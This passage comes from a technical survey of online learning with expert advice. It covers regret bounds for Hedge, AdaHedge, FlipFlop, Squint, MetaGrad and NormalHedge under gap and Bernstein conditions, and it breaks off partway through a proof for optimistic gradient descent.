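For K = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the noisy phase lasts 1,843 rounds and adds at most 65 to the regret. The full bound is 342, of which 250 comes from the constant 25. It falls below the worst-case bound √(T ln K) only after about 51,000 rounds. With a gap of 0.01, the full bound is ten times as large and takes a hundred times as many rounds, about 5 million, to fall below the worst-case bound. Until then, the worst-case bound is the better guarantee. Both bounds always hold, so the guarantee is never worse than √(T ln K), however small the gap.

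The true regret is probably much smaller than the bound of 342. If the losses had the same gap but no noise, with the best action losing exactly 0.4 in every round and the other nine exactly 0.5, the algorithm's total regret would be about 9. Much of the difference between 9 and 342 is a generous allowance for noise.

Mourtada and Gaïffas also proved a lower bound. For at least four actions, a gap below 1/4 and T ≥ (ln K)/(16Δ²), every algorithm has pseudo-regret of at least

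(ln K)/(256Δ)

on some distribution with gap Δ. In the construction, every action loses 0 or 1 on the toss of a fair coin, except for one secret action that loses with probability 1/2 − Δ. A round of losses carries at most 4Δ² units of information about which action is the secret one, while identifying one action among K takes about ln K. After (ln K)/(16Δ²) rounds, the learner has at most a quarter of what it needs. An inequality of Fano's then implies that, averaged over the possible secret actions, it has put most of its choices on the right action with probability at most 3/4.

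In the example, the lower bound is 0.09, about 3,800 times smaller than the upper bound. The first round alone produces that much regret, since a learner who knows nothing picks a worse action nine times in ten and loses an extra 0.1 each time. But the lower bound does show that no algorithm can replace (ln K)/Δ with something that grows more slowly in K or 1/Δ.

Later work has extended both results without narrowing this gap. *From Many Models, One* still uses the constant 25 and quotes a bound of (5 ln K + 25)/Δ on expected regret. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) adapts the lower-bound technique to losses with no upper limit. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) gives a second proof of the upper bound that also covers losses an adversary has partly altered, but its constants give 1,744 (ln K)/Δ.

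### Why a fixed rate and restarts fail

Hedge with a fixed learning rate and Hedge restarted on doubling intervals have nearly the same worst-case guarantees as Hedge with a decreasing rate, but they behave quite differently from it when one action is best by a clear margin. Mourtada and Gaïffas show this on a very easy problem, where one action always loses 0 and the others always lose 1.

With a fixed rate η, the weight on worse actions after n rounds is

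(K − 1)e^(−ηn) / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−ηn))

and its sum over a long game is very nearly (ln K)/η. The rate with the best worst-case bound, √(8 ln K / T), therefore gives regret of about √(T ln K / 8). This is half the worst-case guarantee, on data where one round is enough to identify the best action. For ten actions, the three versions have the following regret:

| Rounds | Fixed rate | Doubling intervals | Decreasing rate |
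|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 54 | 171 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 537 | 1,334 | 1.8 |

The fixed rate is low from the start, and it is lower for longer games, so a learner in a longer game acts more slowly on the same evidence. The restarted version begins with a high rate, but at each restart it discards what it has learnt and has to relearn it at a lower rate. A decreasing rate is high in the early rounds, and by the time it is low, the best action's lead is large enough to compensate. Mourtada and Gaïffas conclude that the decreasing rate is preferable even when the learner knows T.

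A fixed rate is not harmful in itself, as a short proof by Amir and colleagues makes clear. They start from a standard second-order bound for Hedge:

Regret ≤ (ln K)/η + η Σₜ Σₖ wₜ(k) (ℓₜ(k) − ℓₜ(k*))²

where k* is the best action and the regret is measured against it. Each squared difference is at most 1, and for a worse action 1 is at most Δₖ/Δ. In expectation, the double sum is therefore at most the pseudo-regret R divided by Δ, so

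R ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/Δ) R

This is another self-bounding argument. With η = Δ/2 it gives R ≤ 4(ln K)/Δ, or 92 in the example, but the learner must know Δ to choose that rate. The decreasing rate 2√(ln K / t) falls to Δ/2 at round 16(ln K)/Δ² without the learner needing to know Δ.

### AdaHedge

The algorithm AdaHedge, which de Rooij and colleagues developed, sets its learning rate from the losses instead of the clock. Hedge's worst-case bound is (ln K)/η plus the sum of the mixability gaps δₜ = hₜ − mₜ, with each gap replaced by its upper limit η/8. But the learner can calculate δₜ after every round, so AdaHedge uses the actual sum:

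ηₜ = (ln K) / (δ₁ + … + δₜ₋₁)

The learning rate starts at infinity and falls only as the mixability gaps accumulate. This keeps the two parts of the regret in balance, and the regret is at most twice the final sum of these gaps.

A mixability gap is small when the learning rate is low, but also when the learner has put nearly all its weight on one action, or when all actions lose about the same. To capture this, let vₜ be the variance of the loss of an action drawn with the learner's weights in round t, and V the sum of these variances. Then

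Regret ≤ 2√(V ln K) + (4/3) ln K + 2

If one action is clearly best, the weights concentrate on it, the variances shrink and the learning rate levels off at a positive value. AdaHedge then has bounded regret for independent losses, and even a fixed gap is unnecessary: the best action's expected lead need only grow like t^β for some β above 1/2. On arbitrary losses, the regret is at most

2√(L*(T − L*) ln K / T) + (16/3) ln K + 2

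This small-loss bound is also small when even the best action loses in almost every round. For K = 10 and T = 10,000, it never exceeds 166.

AdaHedge can still set its learning rate too low on easy data. A few difficult early rounds add to the sum of mixability gaps, which lowers the learning rate. The lower rate spreads the weights more evenly, so later gaps are larger than they would have been and lower the rate further. De Rooij and colleagues tested this with two actions over 1,000 rounds, in which the second action's lead grew roughly like a chosen power of t. When the lead grew like t^0.6, ending with total losses of 532 and 468, AdaHedge's regret levelled off. When it grew like t^0.4, ending at 508 and 492, the regret kept rising, although follow the leader did very well on both sequences.

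### FlipFlop

To avoid that trap, de Rooij and colleagues built FlipFlop, which alternates between two modes. It starts in "flip" mode, where the learning rate is infinite and it follows the leader. In the more cautious "flop" mode, it sets the learning rate with AdaHedge's formula, counting only the mixability gaps from earlier flop rounds. In both modes the weights depend on the losses from all past rounds, so switching modes discards no evidence.

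FlipFlop keeps a separate sum of mixability gaps for each mode. It leaves the flip mode when the flip sum exceeds 1.91 times the flop sum, and the flop mode when the flop sum exceeds 1.24 times the flip sum. The two sums therefore stay within a constant factor of each other, apart from an overshoot of at most one round, and the regret is at most a constant times the smaller sum.

Each sum also has an upper bound of its own. At an infinite learning rate, the mix loss equals the rise in the smallest total, so the mixability gaps over all rounds add up to exactly the regret of follow the leader. The flip sum, which covers only some of those rounds, cannot exceed it. AdaHedge's analysis bounds the flop sum. Together they give

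Regret ≤ 5.64 × (regret of follow the leader) + 4.64

and a second bound with the same leading term as AdaHedge's, except that 5.64 replaces 2. For K = 10 and T = 10,000, the second bound is at most about 530, roughly three times AdaHedge's.

### Four simulations

Mourtada and Gaïffas compared five algorithms: Hedge with a decreasing rate, Hedge with a fixed rate, Hedge with doubling intervals, AdaHedge and follow the leader. They tested them on four kinds of losses, three of them random, and averaged the results for the random ones over 50 trials.

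| Losses | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten actions that lose 0 or 1: one loses with probability 0.3, two with 0.4, seven with 0.5 | 0.1 | Decreasing-rate Hedge had small, constant regret, close to that of AdaHedge and follow the leader. The fixed-rate and doubling versions had regret of order √T. |
| Ten actions that lose 0 or 1: two lose with probability 0.5, eight with 0.7 | 0 | Every algorithm had regret of order √T, but the fixed-rate and doubling versions had more than the other three. |
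| Ten actions with losses between 0 and 1: one averages 0.04, four 0.08, five 0.5 | 0.04 | AdaHedge did better than decreasing-rate Hedge. |
| Three actions with fixed losses: two take turns losing until round 80, after which one of them always loses 0 and the other 1; the third always loses 3/4 | none (not random) | Follow the leader did badly in the first 80 rounds, and the fixed-rate and doubling versions in the rounds after that. |

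The first simulation has the same K and Δ as the worked example, and its result suggests that the bound of 342 is loose. In the second, the two best actions are equally good, so part of the regret is unavoidable, as with the fair coin. The rest comes from the eight worse actions. Decreasing-rate Hedge, AdaHedge and follow the leader abandon these early, so they add only a constant amount of regret. A theorem that requires a single best action does not cover this case.

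In the third simulation, the best action rarely loses, so a higher learning rate would reduce regret, but the decreasing rate depends only on the round number and cannot adapt to this. In the fourth, the regret of follow the leader is about 40 after 80 rounds and then stops growing, though it would have grown without bound if the alternation had continued.

### Sequences that are not random

The second phase of the proof uses randomness only to show that the best action pulls ahead at a steady rate. Mourtada and Gaïffas therefore extended the result to any sequence on which, from some round τ onwards, one action's total is at least Δt below every other total after t rounds. On such a sequence, Hedge with rate 2√(ln K / t) satisfies

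Regret ≤ √(τ ln K) + (2.42 ln K + 1.42 ln(1/Δ) + 4)/Δ

The first term is the worst-case regret from the rounds before the lead is established, when an adversary can choose the losses arbitrarily. A similar bound holds for any Hedge algorithm with a worst-case guarantee of order √(T ln K) and a learning rate at least a constant times √(ln K / t), including AdaHedge.

The bound holds for every valid pair of τ and Δ, so one can choose the pair that makes it smallest. In the fourth simulation, the lead is at least 0.04t from round 83 onwards, which gives a bound of about 290. The lead is at least t/2 from round 159 onwards, which gives a bound of about 28.

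A related result covers random losses that are not independent. It requires only that the same action always has an expected loss in the next round at least Δ below that of every other action, whatever has happened so far. Mourtada and Gaïffas obtained pseudo-regret of order (ln K + ln(1/Δ))/Δ in this case. Bilodeau, Negrea and Roy (2020), in *Relaxing the I.I.D. Assumption*, later removed the ln(1/Δ) term, although the constant in front of ln K rises from about 10 to about 86.

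Bilodeau and colleagues also examined the case where several actions can take turns being best. If K₀ of the K actions can do so, and the others are always worse by at least Δ, the best possible regret is of order √(T ln K₀) + (ln K)/Δ. Hedge with the decreasing rate achieves this when K₀ is 1 or K, but for values of K₀ in between, its regret can be of order √(T ln K). Once the inferior actions have negligible weight, the learning rate is still the one for K actions, which is too high for the few that remain. For the rate 2√(ln K / t), the explicit lower bound behind this claim applies only with about 10³⁴ actions or more, so it describes how regret grows with K, not regret in games of practical size. Bilodeau and colleagues achieve the best possible order of regret by combining decreasing-rate Hedge with an algorithm that lowers the learning rate as the weights concentrate.

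Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that, even with independent losses and a single best action, the pseudo-regret of the decreasing rate eventually reaches at least order 1/Δ, up to a power of ln K. This holds for every such distribution, including those where the near-best actions almost always lose the same amount as the best one. Some other algorithms have low regret on those distributions, however small the gap is.

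## When near-best actions behave like the best one

The gap measures how much worse the second-best action is on average, but not how hard it is to tell the two actions apart. Suppose the best of 100 weather services makes the same forecast as any given rival on 99% of days, and is right on three quarters of the days when they differ. Each rival's average daily loss is then 0.01 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 0.005 higher. With Δ = 0.005, the bound for decreasing-rate Hedge, (4 ln K + 25)/Δ, is about 8,700, which is larger than the worst-case bound √(T ln K) for the first 16 million rounds.

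The learning problem is much easier than that, because days on which two services agree add no noise to the comparison between them. After n days the best service leads a rival by 0.005n on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1√n, so the average lead exceeds one standard deviation after 400 days. If the services erred independently, each on about 30% of days, the standard deviation would be about 0.65√n and the lead would take about 17,000 days to exceed it. A learner that followed the rival until then would lose about 84 more than the best service on average, compared with 2 more when the services usually agree.

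In general, if the loss difference has mean Δ and second moment s, the better action can be identified after about s/Δ² rounds, and following the wrong one until then adds about s/Δ to the regret. A tiny gap Δ therefore adds little regret if s is tiny too, which is why Mourtada and Gaïffas call the gap a "rather brittle" measure of difficulty.

### The Bernstein condition

The Bernstein condition turns this comparison of the second moment with the mean into a definition. Let k* be the action with the smallest expected loss. The losses satisfy the condition with constant B and exponent β, where β is between 0 and 1, if for every action k and every round t

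E[(ℓₜ(k) − ℓₜ(k*))²] ≤ B (E[ℓₜ(k) − ℓₜ(k*)])^β

where both expectations are conditional on the past. The losses need not be independent, but the same action k* must be best in every round. With β = 0 and B = 1 the condition always holds and is no help. With β = 1 the second moment is at most B times the mean. The 100 services satisfy this with B = 2, because the second moment is 0.01 and the mean is 0.005.

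A gap implies the condition with β = 1 and B = 1/Δ, since for any worse action

E[(ℓₜ(k) − ℓₜ(k*))²] ≤ 1 = Δ/Δ ≤ (1/Δ) E[ℓₜ(k) − ℓₜ(k*)]

Mourtada and Gaïffas improve the constant to B = 1 + 2a/Δ, where a is the best action's expected loss. If the best service is wrong on 1% of days and the others on 3%, this gives B = 2 instead of 50, even if the services' errors are independent.

In classification, B can stay small even as the gap shrinks to zero. Let each action be a classifier, a rule that labels every input 0 or 1 and loses 1 when the label is wrong. Suppose the best classifier always chooses the more likely label, and that this label is correct with probability at least 0.8 on every input. If another classifier disagrees with the best one on a fraction q of inputs, the squared loss difference is 1 on those inputs and 0 elsewhere, so the second moment is q. Where they disagree, the best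 classifier's average loss is lower by at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the mean difference over all inputs is at least 0.6q. The condition therefore holds with β = 1 and B = 1/0.6, or about 1.7, however small q is.

Intermediate exponents arise when some labels are close to coin flips. Suppose the input x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 with probability x. The best rule answers 1 when x exceeds 1/2. A rule whose threshold is a distance d from 1/2 disagrees with the best rule on a fraction d of inputs, but most of those labels are nearly random, so its expected loss is only d² higher. If d is 0.001, for example, the expected loss is one millionth higher. The difference in loss between the two rules has mean d² and second moment d, which is the square root of the mean, so B = 1 and β = 1/2.

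Koolen, Grünwald and van Erven (2018), in *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning*, give an example in which the rounds depend on one another. The data are a binary sequence, and the probability p of a 1 depends on the previous m symbols. The actions are all the rules that predict the next symbol from those m. A rule's loss differs from the best rule's only in rounds where their predictions differ, and there the squared difference is 1 and the mean difference is |2p − 1|. The condition therefore holds with β = 1 and B equal to the largest value of 1/|2p − 1|, even though most rules have no gap in the many rounds where they agree with the best one.

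### Second-order bounds

To benefit from the condition, an algorithm needs a regret bound that contains squared loss differences. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz proved such bounds for Hedge in 2007, including one of order √(V ln K), where V is the same total variance as in AdaHedge's bound.

A second form compares the learner with each action separately. Let rₜ(k) = hₜ − ℓₜ(k) be the learner's regret against action k in round t, where hₜ is the learner's loss. Write R(k) for the sum of rₜ(k) over rounds and V(k) for the sum of its squares. The goal is a bound of the form

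R(k) ≤ C₁√(V(k) ln K) + C₂ ln K

for every action k. *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* obtained such a bound, apart from terms in ln ln T, with an algorithm called Adapt-ML-Prod. The algorithm multiplies an action's weight by 1 + ηrₜ(k) after each round, and gives every action its own learning rate η, which falls as that action's V(k) grows.

Later work has tightened the 2014 theorem. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) removes a factor of √(ln ln T) and proves

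R(k) ≤ 4A√(1 + V(k)) + 4A² + 2 ln K

where A² = ln K + ln(1 + ½ ln(1 + T)). For K = 10 and T = 10,000, this is about 8.0√(1 + V(k)) + 21.

### Squint and its many learning rates

*Second-order Quantile Methods for Experts and Combinatorial Games* (Koolen and van Erven, 2015) introduced Squint, an algorithm that does not require choosing a learning rate. It is easiest to explain with a single fixed rate η of at most 1/2. Before each round, the learner gives action k a weight proportional to exp(ηR(k) − η²V(k)), where R(k) and V(k) are computed over the rounds so far. Let Φ be the sum of these exponentials over all actions, which starts at K.

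A new round multiplies the term for action k by exp(ηrₜ(k) − η²rₜ(k)²). Since exp(x − x²) ≤ 1 + x for every x ≥ −1/2, this factor is at most 1 + ηrₜ(k). The change in Φ is therefore at most a multiple of Σₖ wₜ(k) rₜ(k), and that sum is zero, because the learner's loss is the weighted average of the actions' losses. So Φ never exceeds K, and neither does any single term in it. Taking logarithms gives

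R(k) ≤ (ln K)/η + ηV(k)

If the best rate, √(ln K / V(k)), is at most 1/2, it makes the right side 2√(V(k) ln K). But this rate depends on V(k), a total that the learner doesn't know in advance and that differs between actions.

Squint averages the exponentials over all rates η between 0 and 1/2. The average still never increases if the learner includes a factor η in the weights, to match the factor η in the change at each rate. If the rates near the best one make up a reasonable share of the average, they alone give nearly the same bound.

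The remaining choice is how to weight the rates. Equal weights may put very little weight near the best rate. If V(k) is a million, the best rate is of order 1/1,000. The rates within a factor of two below it make up about a thousandth of the range, which adds about ln 1,000 ≈ 7 to ln K. Koolen and van Erven instead use weights proportional to 1/η, which give the same total weight to every range of rates that spans a factor of two. There are about nine such ranges between 1/1,000 and 1/2, so the added term is about ln 9 ≈ 2.2. In general, not knowing the best rate adds a term of order ln ln T.

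Weights of 1/η have an infinite integral near zero, so they are not a probability distribution. This turns out to do no harm. The 1/η cancels the factor η in the learner's weights, which become

wₜ(k) ∝ ∫₀^(1/2) exp(ηR(k) − η²V(k)) dη

The integral has a closed form, so Squint needs about as much computation per round as Hedge.

In *A Short Note on a Variant of the Squint Algorithm*, Luo (2026) restates the 2015 bound without improving it. For equal initial weights on K actions it is

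R(k) ≤ √(2V(k)) (1 + √(2 ln(K(½ + ln(T + 1))))) + 5 ln(1 + K(1 + 2 ln(T + 1)))

For K = 10 and T = 10,000, Squint's bound is about 5.7√V(k) + 26. This is below Hedge's worst-case bound of 107 only if V(k) is less than about 200, out of a possible 10,000. If V(k) is close to its maximum, Squint's bound is more than five times Hedge's.

### How fast regret grows

A second-order bound and the Bernstein condition together give a self-bounding argument, which Mourtada and Gaïffas present in a short form. Apply the bound to k*, and let R be the pseudo-regret and ρₜ the expected regret in round t, so that the ρₜ add up to R. The task is to bound V(k*) in terms of R:

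- The learner's loss is a weighted average, so by convexity (hₜ − ℓₜ(k*))² ≤ Σₖ wₜ(k) (ℓₜ(k) − ℓₜ(k*))².
- By the Bernstein condition, the expectation of the right side is at most B times a weighted average of mean differences raised to the power β. Since x^β is concave, this is at most Bρₜ^β.
- Again by concavity, Σₜ ρₜ^β is at most T(R/T)^β = T^(1−β) R^β.

The expected value of V(k*) is therefore at most B T^(1−β) R^β, and

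R ≤ C₁√(B ln K · T^(1−β) R^β) + C₂ ln K

If the first term on the right is the larger of the two, R is at most twice that term, and solving for R gives

R ≤ (4C₁² B ln K)^(1/(2−β)) T^((1−β)/(2−β))

Otherwise R is at most 2C₂ ln K. The growth with T, leaving out all constants and logarithms, is as follows:

| β | Growth of regret | At T = 10,000 | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T^(1/2) | 100 | 1,000 |
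| 1/4 | T^(3/7) | 52 | 373 |
| 1/2 | T^(1/3) | 22 | 100 |
| 3/4 | T^(1/5) | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | constant | 1 | 1 |

For Squint, the "constant" includes a factor of ln ln T. The learner does not need B or β as input. Koolen and colleagues prove the same rates with high probability as well as in expectation, and argue from known results in statistical learning that faster rates are not possible in general.

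For the 100 services with B = 2, Squint's explicit bound over a million rounds is R ≤ 6.8√(2R) + 40, which gives R of at most about 160. Hedge's worst-case bound, √(T ln K / 2), is about 1,500, and the gap bound for decreasing-rate Hedge is 8,700. Over 10,000 rounds, though, Hedge's worst-case bound is only 152, so Squint's bound is better only in long games.

Follow the leader can fail under this condition when there are infinitely many actions. Koolen and colleagues consider actions that lose 1/2 + δ with probability (1 + δ)/2 and 1/2 − δ otherwise, with a different δ for each action and δ = 0 for the best. The mean difference and its second moment are both δ², so B = β = 1. But if infinitely many actions have δ above some fixed level, some of them will have had the lower of their two possible losses in every round so far. Follow the leader always picks one of these, and its regret grows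 in proportion to T. Squint can start with unequal weights that add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 over the best action's initial weight then replaces ln K.

### Where decreasing-rate Hedge stays slow

Hedge with the rate 2√(ln K / t) gains nothing from the Bernstein condition. Mourtada and Gaïffas show this with a problem that has no noise at all. One action always loses 0, and every other action always loses

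Δ = ½√(ln K / T)

The second moment Δ² is at most the mean Δ, so B = β = 1. After t rounds the best action leads by Δt, and the product of this lead and the learning rate is about √(t/T) ln K. Hedge begins to concentrate its weight when this product reaches ln K, which happens only as the game ends. The regret is at least √(T ln K)/6.

For ten actions and a million rounds, this lower bound is about 250, and the actual regret is close to 490. Follow the leader has regret below 0.001, all of it from the first round. Squint guarantees regret of at most about 29, because no round adds more than Δ² to V(k*). The example doesn't contradict Hedge's constant regret for any fixed gap, because Δ changes with T.

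The learning rate 2√(ln K / t) is about right when two losses differ by random amounts of order 1. A much higher rate would be safe when near-best actions almost always have the same loss as the best one. Squint and Adapt-ML-Prod adjust to such cases because they measure the squared differences, and AdaHedge also benefits from the Bernstein condition. Mourtada and Gaïffas note that no such adjustment is possible in the bandit setting, because a learner that sees one loss per round cannot observe how the losses of two actions vary together.

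### Convex losses and MetaGrad

MetaGrad, which Koolen and van Erven introduced in 2016, brings the idea of combining many learning rates to online convex optimisation. Let gₜ be the gradient of fₜ at the learner's point xₜ, and u any fixed point. By convexity, the regret against u is at most the linearised regret R̃(u) = Σₜ (xₜ − u)·gₜ. Define V(u) = Σₜ ((xₜ − u)·gₜ)². As Koolen and colleagues state it, MetaGrad's guarantee is

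R̃(u) ≤ √(V(u) A) + DGA

for every u, where A is of order d ln T. MetaGrad also has regret of order DG√T on every sequence.

The Bernstein condition carries over if we replace the loss difference with (x − x*)·∇fₜ(x), where x* minimises the expected loss. The same derivation then gives regret of order T^((1−β)/(2−β)), multiplied by powers of B and d ln T. For β = 1, the regret is of order B d ln T.

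This can happen even when the losses have no curvature. Let the set be the unit ball and the losses be x·g, where the vectors g are independent draws of length at most 1 with a mean of length m > 0. The best point x* lies on the sphere, opposite the mean. Because the sphere curves, the expected loss at any point x in the ball exceeds that at x* by at least (m/2)‖x − x*‖², while the second moment of (x − x*)·g is at most ‖x − x*‖². The condition therefore holds with β = 1 and B = 2/m. Huang and colleagues showed in 2017 that an ordinary follow-the-regularised-leader algorithm also achieves regret of order ln T here.

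Curved losses give logarithmic regret from the same bound on every sequence, random or not. For μ-strongly convex losses, the definition gives

fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(u) ≤ (xₜ − u)·gₜ − (μ/2)‖xₜ − u‖²

Since ((xₜ − u)·gₜ)² is at most G²‖xₜ − u‖², the subtracted term is at least c((xₜ − u)·gₜ)² with c = μ/(2G²). Summing over rounds,

Regret ≤ R̃(u) − cV(u) ≤ √(V(u) A) − cV(u) + DGA ≤ A/(4c) + DGA

The last step holds for any V(u), because √(V(u)A) − cV(u) is at most A/(4c). With linear losses, a large V(u) would weaken the guarantee, but here the subtracted term cV(u) grows faster than the square root.

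For α-exp-concave losses, write z = (xₜ − u)·gₜ. The function exp(−αfₜ) is concave and so lies below its tangent at xₜ, which gives

fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(u) ≤ ln(1 + αz)/α ≤ z − (α/4)z²

where the second inequality requires α|z| ≤ 1. Reducing α to 1/(DG) if necessary ensures this, since an exp-concave loss remains so for any smaller α. The argument above then applies with c = α/4.

MetaGrad therefore has regret of order d ln T in both cases, without taking the type of loss, α or μ as input. This bound matches that of the online Newton step for exp-concave losses. For strongly convex losses, it is worse than that of online gradient descent by a factor of order d. Wang, Lu and Zhang removed this factor in 2019 with another algorithm that adapts to the type of loss.

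### One variance for every comparison

When many actions are good, the learner may not need to find the best one. The ε-quantile regret compares the learner with the εK-th best of K actions by total loss. If 100 out of 1,000 services are equally good, the learner need only match the hundredth-best, so ε = 0.1, and ln(1/ε) = 2.3 can replace ln K = 6.9 in the regret bound. Squint's bound improves in this way, but its variance term depends on which group of actions the learner is compared with.

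In 2016 Yoav Freund asked whether one algorithm could have regret of order √(V ln(1/ε)) for every ε at once. Here V is the single total that appears in AdaHedge's bound, the loss variance under the learner's own weights. Freund conjectured that NormalHedge, an algorithm from 2009, already achieved this. In *Open Problem* (2020), Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo gave reasons to doubt that any algorithm could, and linked the question to contextual bandits. In that setting the learner sees information called the context before each round and competes with policies, which are rules that map contexts to actions.

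Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, proved that no algorithm achieves Freund's bound, even up to logarithmic factors. They start from a game with three actions, in which a safe policy always plays the third action and k other policies choose between the first two according to the context. The first two actions have opposite losses, so playing either one reveals how all k policies would have done, while playing the third reveals nothing. One of the k policies may be better than the safe one, but finding out whether such a policy exists takes about as many plays of the first two actions as identifying it, and each of those plays adds regret against the safe policy. So if a learner picks its policy before seeing the context and guarantees regret U₁ against the safe policy and U₂ against all the policies, with U₂ well below T,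 then U₁U₂ must be at least of order T ln k.

An algorithm with Freund's bound would break this limit. The learner runs it on a pool of k copies of the safe policy and the k other policies. Half of the pool is then the safe policy, so matching the median action is enough to match the safe policy, and ln(1/ε) is only ln 2. The learner explores in a fraction γ of rounds and follows the algorithm's choice in the rest. To estimate a policy's loss, it divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it, then multiplies by γ/2 to keep the result between 0 and 1.

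The expected V is at most γ²T, even though dividing by small probabilities normally produces a large variance. A policy whose loss the learner rarely observes also has little weight, and in V this weight cancels the small probability. After undoing the scaling, U₁ is of order γT + √T and U₂ is of order γT + √(T ln k). With γ = 1/√T, their product is of order T√(ln k), which is smaller than a lower bound of order T ln k would allow once k is large.

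The cancellation depends on V using the learner's own weights. Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*, obtained a bound close to the one that Freund had asked for by using different ones. Their version of NormalHedge assigns each action the potential

φ(x, v) = exp(x²/(2v))/√v

where x is the learner's regret against the action so far, or zero if that regret is negative, and v is an internal clock shared by all actions. The learner's weights are proportional to the slope of φ in x. After every round, the algorithm advances v just enough to keep the total potential constant.

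For small losses, the size of this advance follows from a short calculation. The slope terms cancel, because the weighted average of the rₜ(k) is zero. What remains is an increase of half the sum of φ″ rₜ(k)², where φ″ is the second derivative in x. The potential obeys the heat equation run backwards in time, so advancing v by a small amount lowers the total by half that amount times the sum of φ″. The two effects balance when v advances by

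Σₖ qₜ(k) rₜ(k)², with qₜ(k) ∝ φ″

The clock therefore measures a variance, with weights q that come from the curvature of the potential instead of its slope. Let V_q be the sum of these terms. For losses of ordinary size, the clock advances by at most twice as much, provided that it starts at v₀ = 512e² ln K. The regret bound for every ε is then

√((v₀ + 2V_q)(ln(v₀ + 2V_q) + 2 ln(1/ε)))

With ten actions, the starting value v₀ is about 8,700. Even if V_q = 0, the bound against the single best action is then 345, which is above Hedge's worst-case guarantee for the first 100,000 rounds. Freund and colleagues report that they have since improved the bound to order √((V_q + ln K) ln(1/ε)), with a lower bound that matches up to a constant.

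Marinov and Zimmert's argument does not rule this out. When q differs from the learner's weights, the cancellation is incomplete, and the general estimate for V_q is of order γT instead of γ²T. With that estimate, no γ keeps both U₂ below T and the product U₁U₂ below T ln k.

The new variance, V_q, can be larger than the old one, V. If one action always loses 0 and the others always lose 1, the learner plays only the best action from the second round on, and V stops growing. But q still gives weight to the other actions, so V_q grows in proportion to T. Freund and colleagues fix this with a refined total that leaves out an action until the learner's regret against it becomes positive.

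Luo reached a similar result at about the same time by changing Squint. The variant replaces the separate totals V(k) with one shared total and again uses curvature weights. These weights depend on the updated total, which depends on the weights, so the algorithm finds a consistent value by binary search in each round. The regret bound is Squint's with the shared total in place of V(k). It keeps the ln ln T term but needs no large starting value. Neither bound is always better, because V(k) may be smaller or larger than the shared total.

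Freund and colleagues also compared NormalHedge with Squint on a constructed sequence of 60 rounds, in which one action leads early and a second overtakes it for good in round 25. With one copy of each action, both algorithms switched to the second, and NormalHedge switched sooner. With 100 copies of the first action, Squint began with 100/101 of its weight on them, switched later and had much higher regret. NormalHedge's behaviour hardly changed, and its final regret was below 1 in both cases.

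The improved bound for NormalHedge uses different weights in the variance from those Freund originally requested, and it adds ln K. In October 2026, Luo and Zhang proved that adding ln K alone is not enough. According to Freund and colleagues, Luo and Zhang's construction shows that no algorithm has regret of order √((V + ln K) ln(1/ε)) for every ε when V uses the learner's own weights. It is still unknown whether an algorithm can keep the curvature weights of NormalHedge and do without the ln K.

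## When the next loss can be predicted from the past

The alternating sequence on which follow the leader does badly is trivial for a learner who notices the alternation, because each round's losses repeat those of two rounds earlier. But none of the quantities in the last three sections is small on this sequence. The best action loses about T/2, neither action keeps a lasting lead, and the two actions' losses differ by 1 in almost every round. A measure of predictability has to compare each loss with what the learner could have expected.

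### Three measures of change

Write gₜ for the gradient of fₜ at the learner's point xₜ. For a linear loss this is simply the loss vector. Three sums of squared distances measure how much the losses change:

- Q_mean = Σₜ ‖gₜ − ḡ‖², where ḡ is the average of the gradients over the whole game. This is the variance around the mean, multiplied by T.
- Q_step = Σₜ maxₓ ‖∇fₜ(x) − ∇fₜ₋₁(x)‖², summed from the second round onwards. This is the gradient variation.
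- Q_guess = Σₜ ‖gₜ − mₜ‖², where mₜ is any guess that the learner can make before round t.

*Extracting Certainty from Uncertainty* (Hazan and Kale, 2010) proved that variation around the mean can replace T in the regret bound, both in the expert setting and for linear losses on a convex set. Chiang and six co-authors introduced gradient variation in 2012. *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2012) allowed any guess of the next loss, such as the last loss, the average so far, the loss k rounds ago or the forecast of a time-series model.

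The measures can differ greatly, as the table shows for four sequences of 10,000 linear losses in the plane, each a vector of length 1. In the last column, the guess is the loss from two rounds earlier, or zero in the first two rounds.

| Sequence | Q_mean | Q_step | Q_guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same vector for 5,000 rounds, then its opposite | 10,000 | 4 | 10 |
| A steady rotation, one turn every 100 rounds | 10,000 | 39 | 160 |
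| A vector and its opposite in alternation | 10,000 | 40,000 | 2 |
| A fixed direction, tilted by 0.1 to one side or the other on a coin toss | 100 | 200 | 200 |

For linear losses, Q_step is at most four times Q_mean and can be thousands of times smaller. Guess error can roughly match either measure, depending on the guess. If the guess is the last gradient and the losses are linear, guess error is close to Q_step. If the guess is the average of the gradients so far, guess error exceeds Q_mean by at most order G² ln T, because guessing the average amounts to running follow the leader on squared error.

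All three measures are large when the losses are noisy. Suppose two weather services err independently, one on 30% of days and the other on 50%. The individual errors are unpredictable, so all three measures grow in proportion to T, even though the gap between the error rates makes the problem easy.

### The optimistic update

Optimistic gradient descent keeps a base point yₜ in addition to the point xₜ that it plays. Each round has three steps:

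1. The learner takes a provisional step from yₜ using the guess, and plays the permitted point xₜ nearest to yₜ − ηmₜ.
2. It observes the loss function and computes the true gradient gₜ at xₜ.
3. It goes back to yₜ and repeats the step with the true gradient, so yₜ₊₁ is the permitted point nearest to yₜ − ηgₜ.

The third step starts from yₜ, not xₜ, so a bad guess affects only the round in which the learner uses it. If every guess is zero, xₜ equals yₜ and the algorithm is ordinary online gradient descent.

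Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013), in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences*, give a short proof of the regret bound. For any fixed point u, it splits the linearised regret in a round into three parts:

(xₜ − u)·gₜ = (xₜ − yₜ₊₁)·(gₜ − mₜ) + (xₜ − yₜ₊₁)·mₜ + (yₜ₊₁ − u)·gₜ

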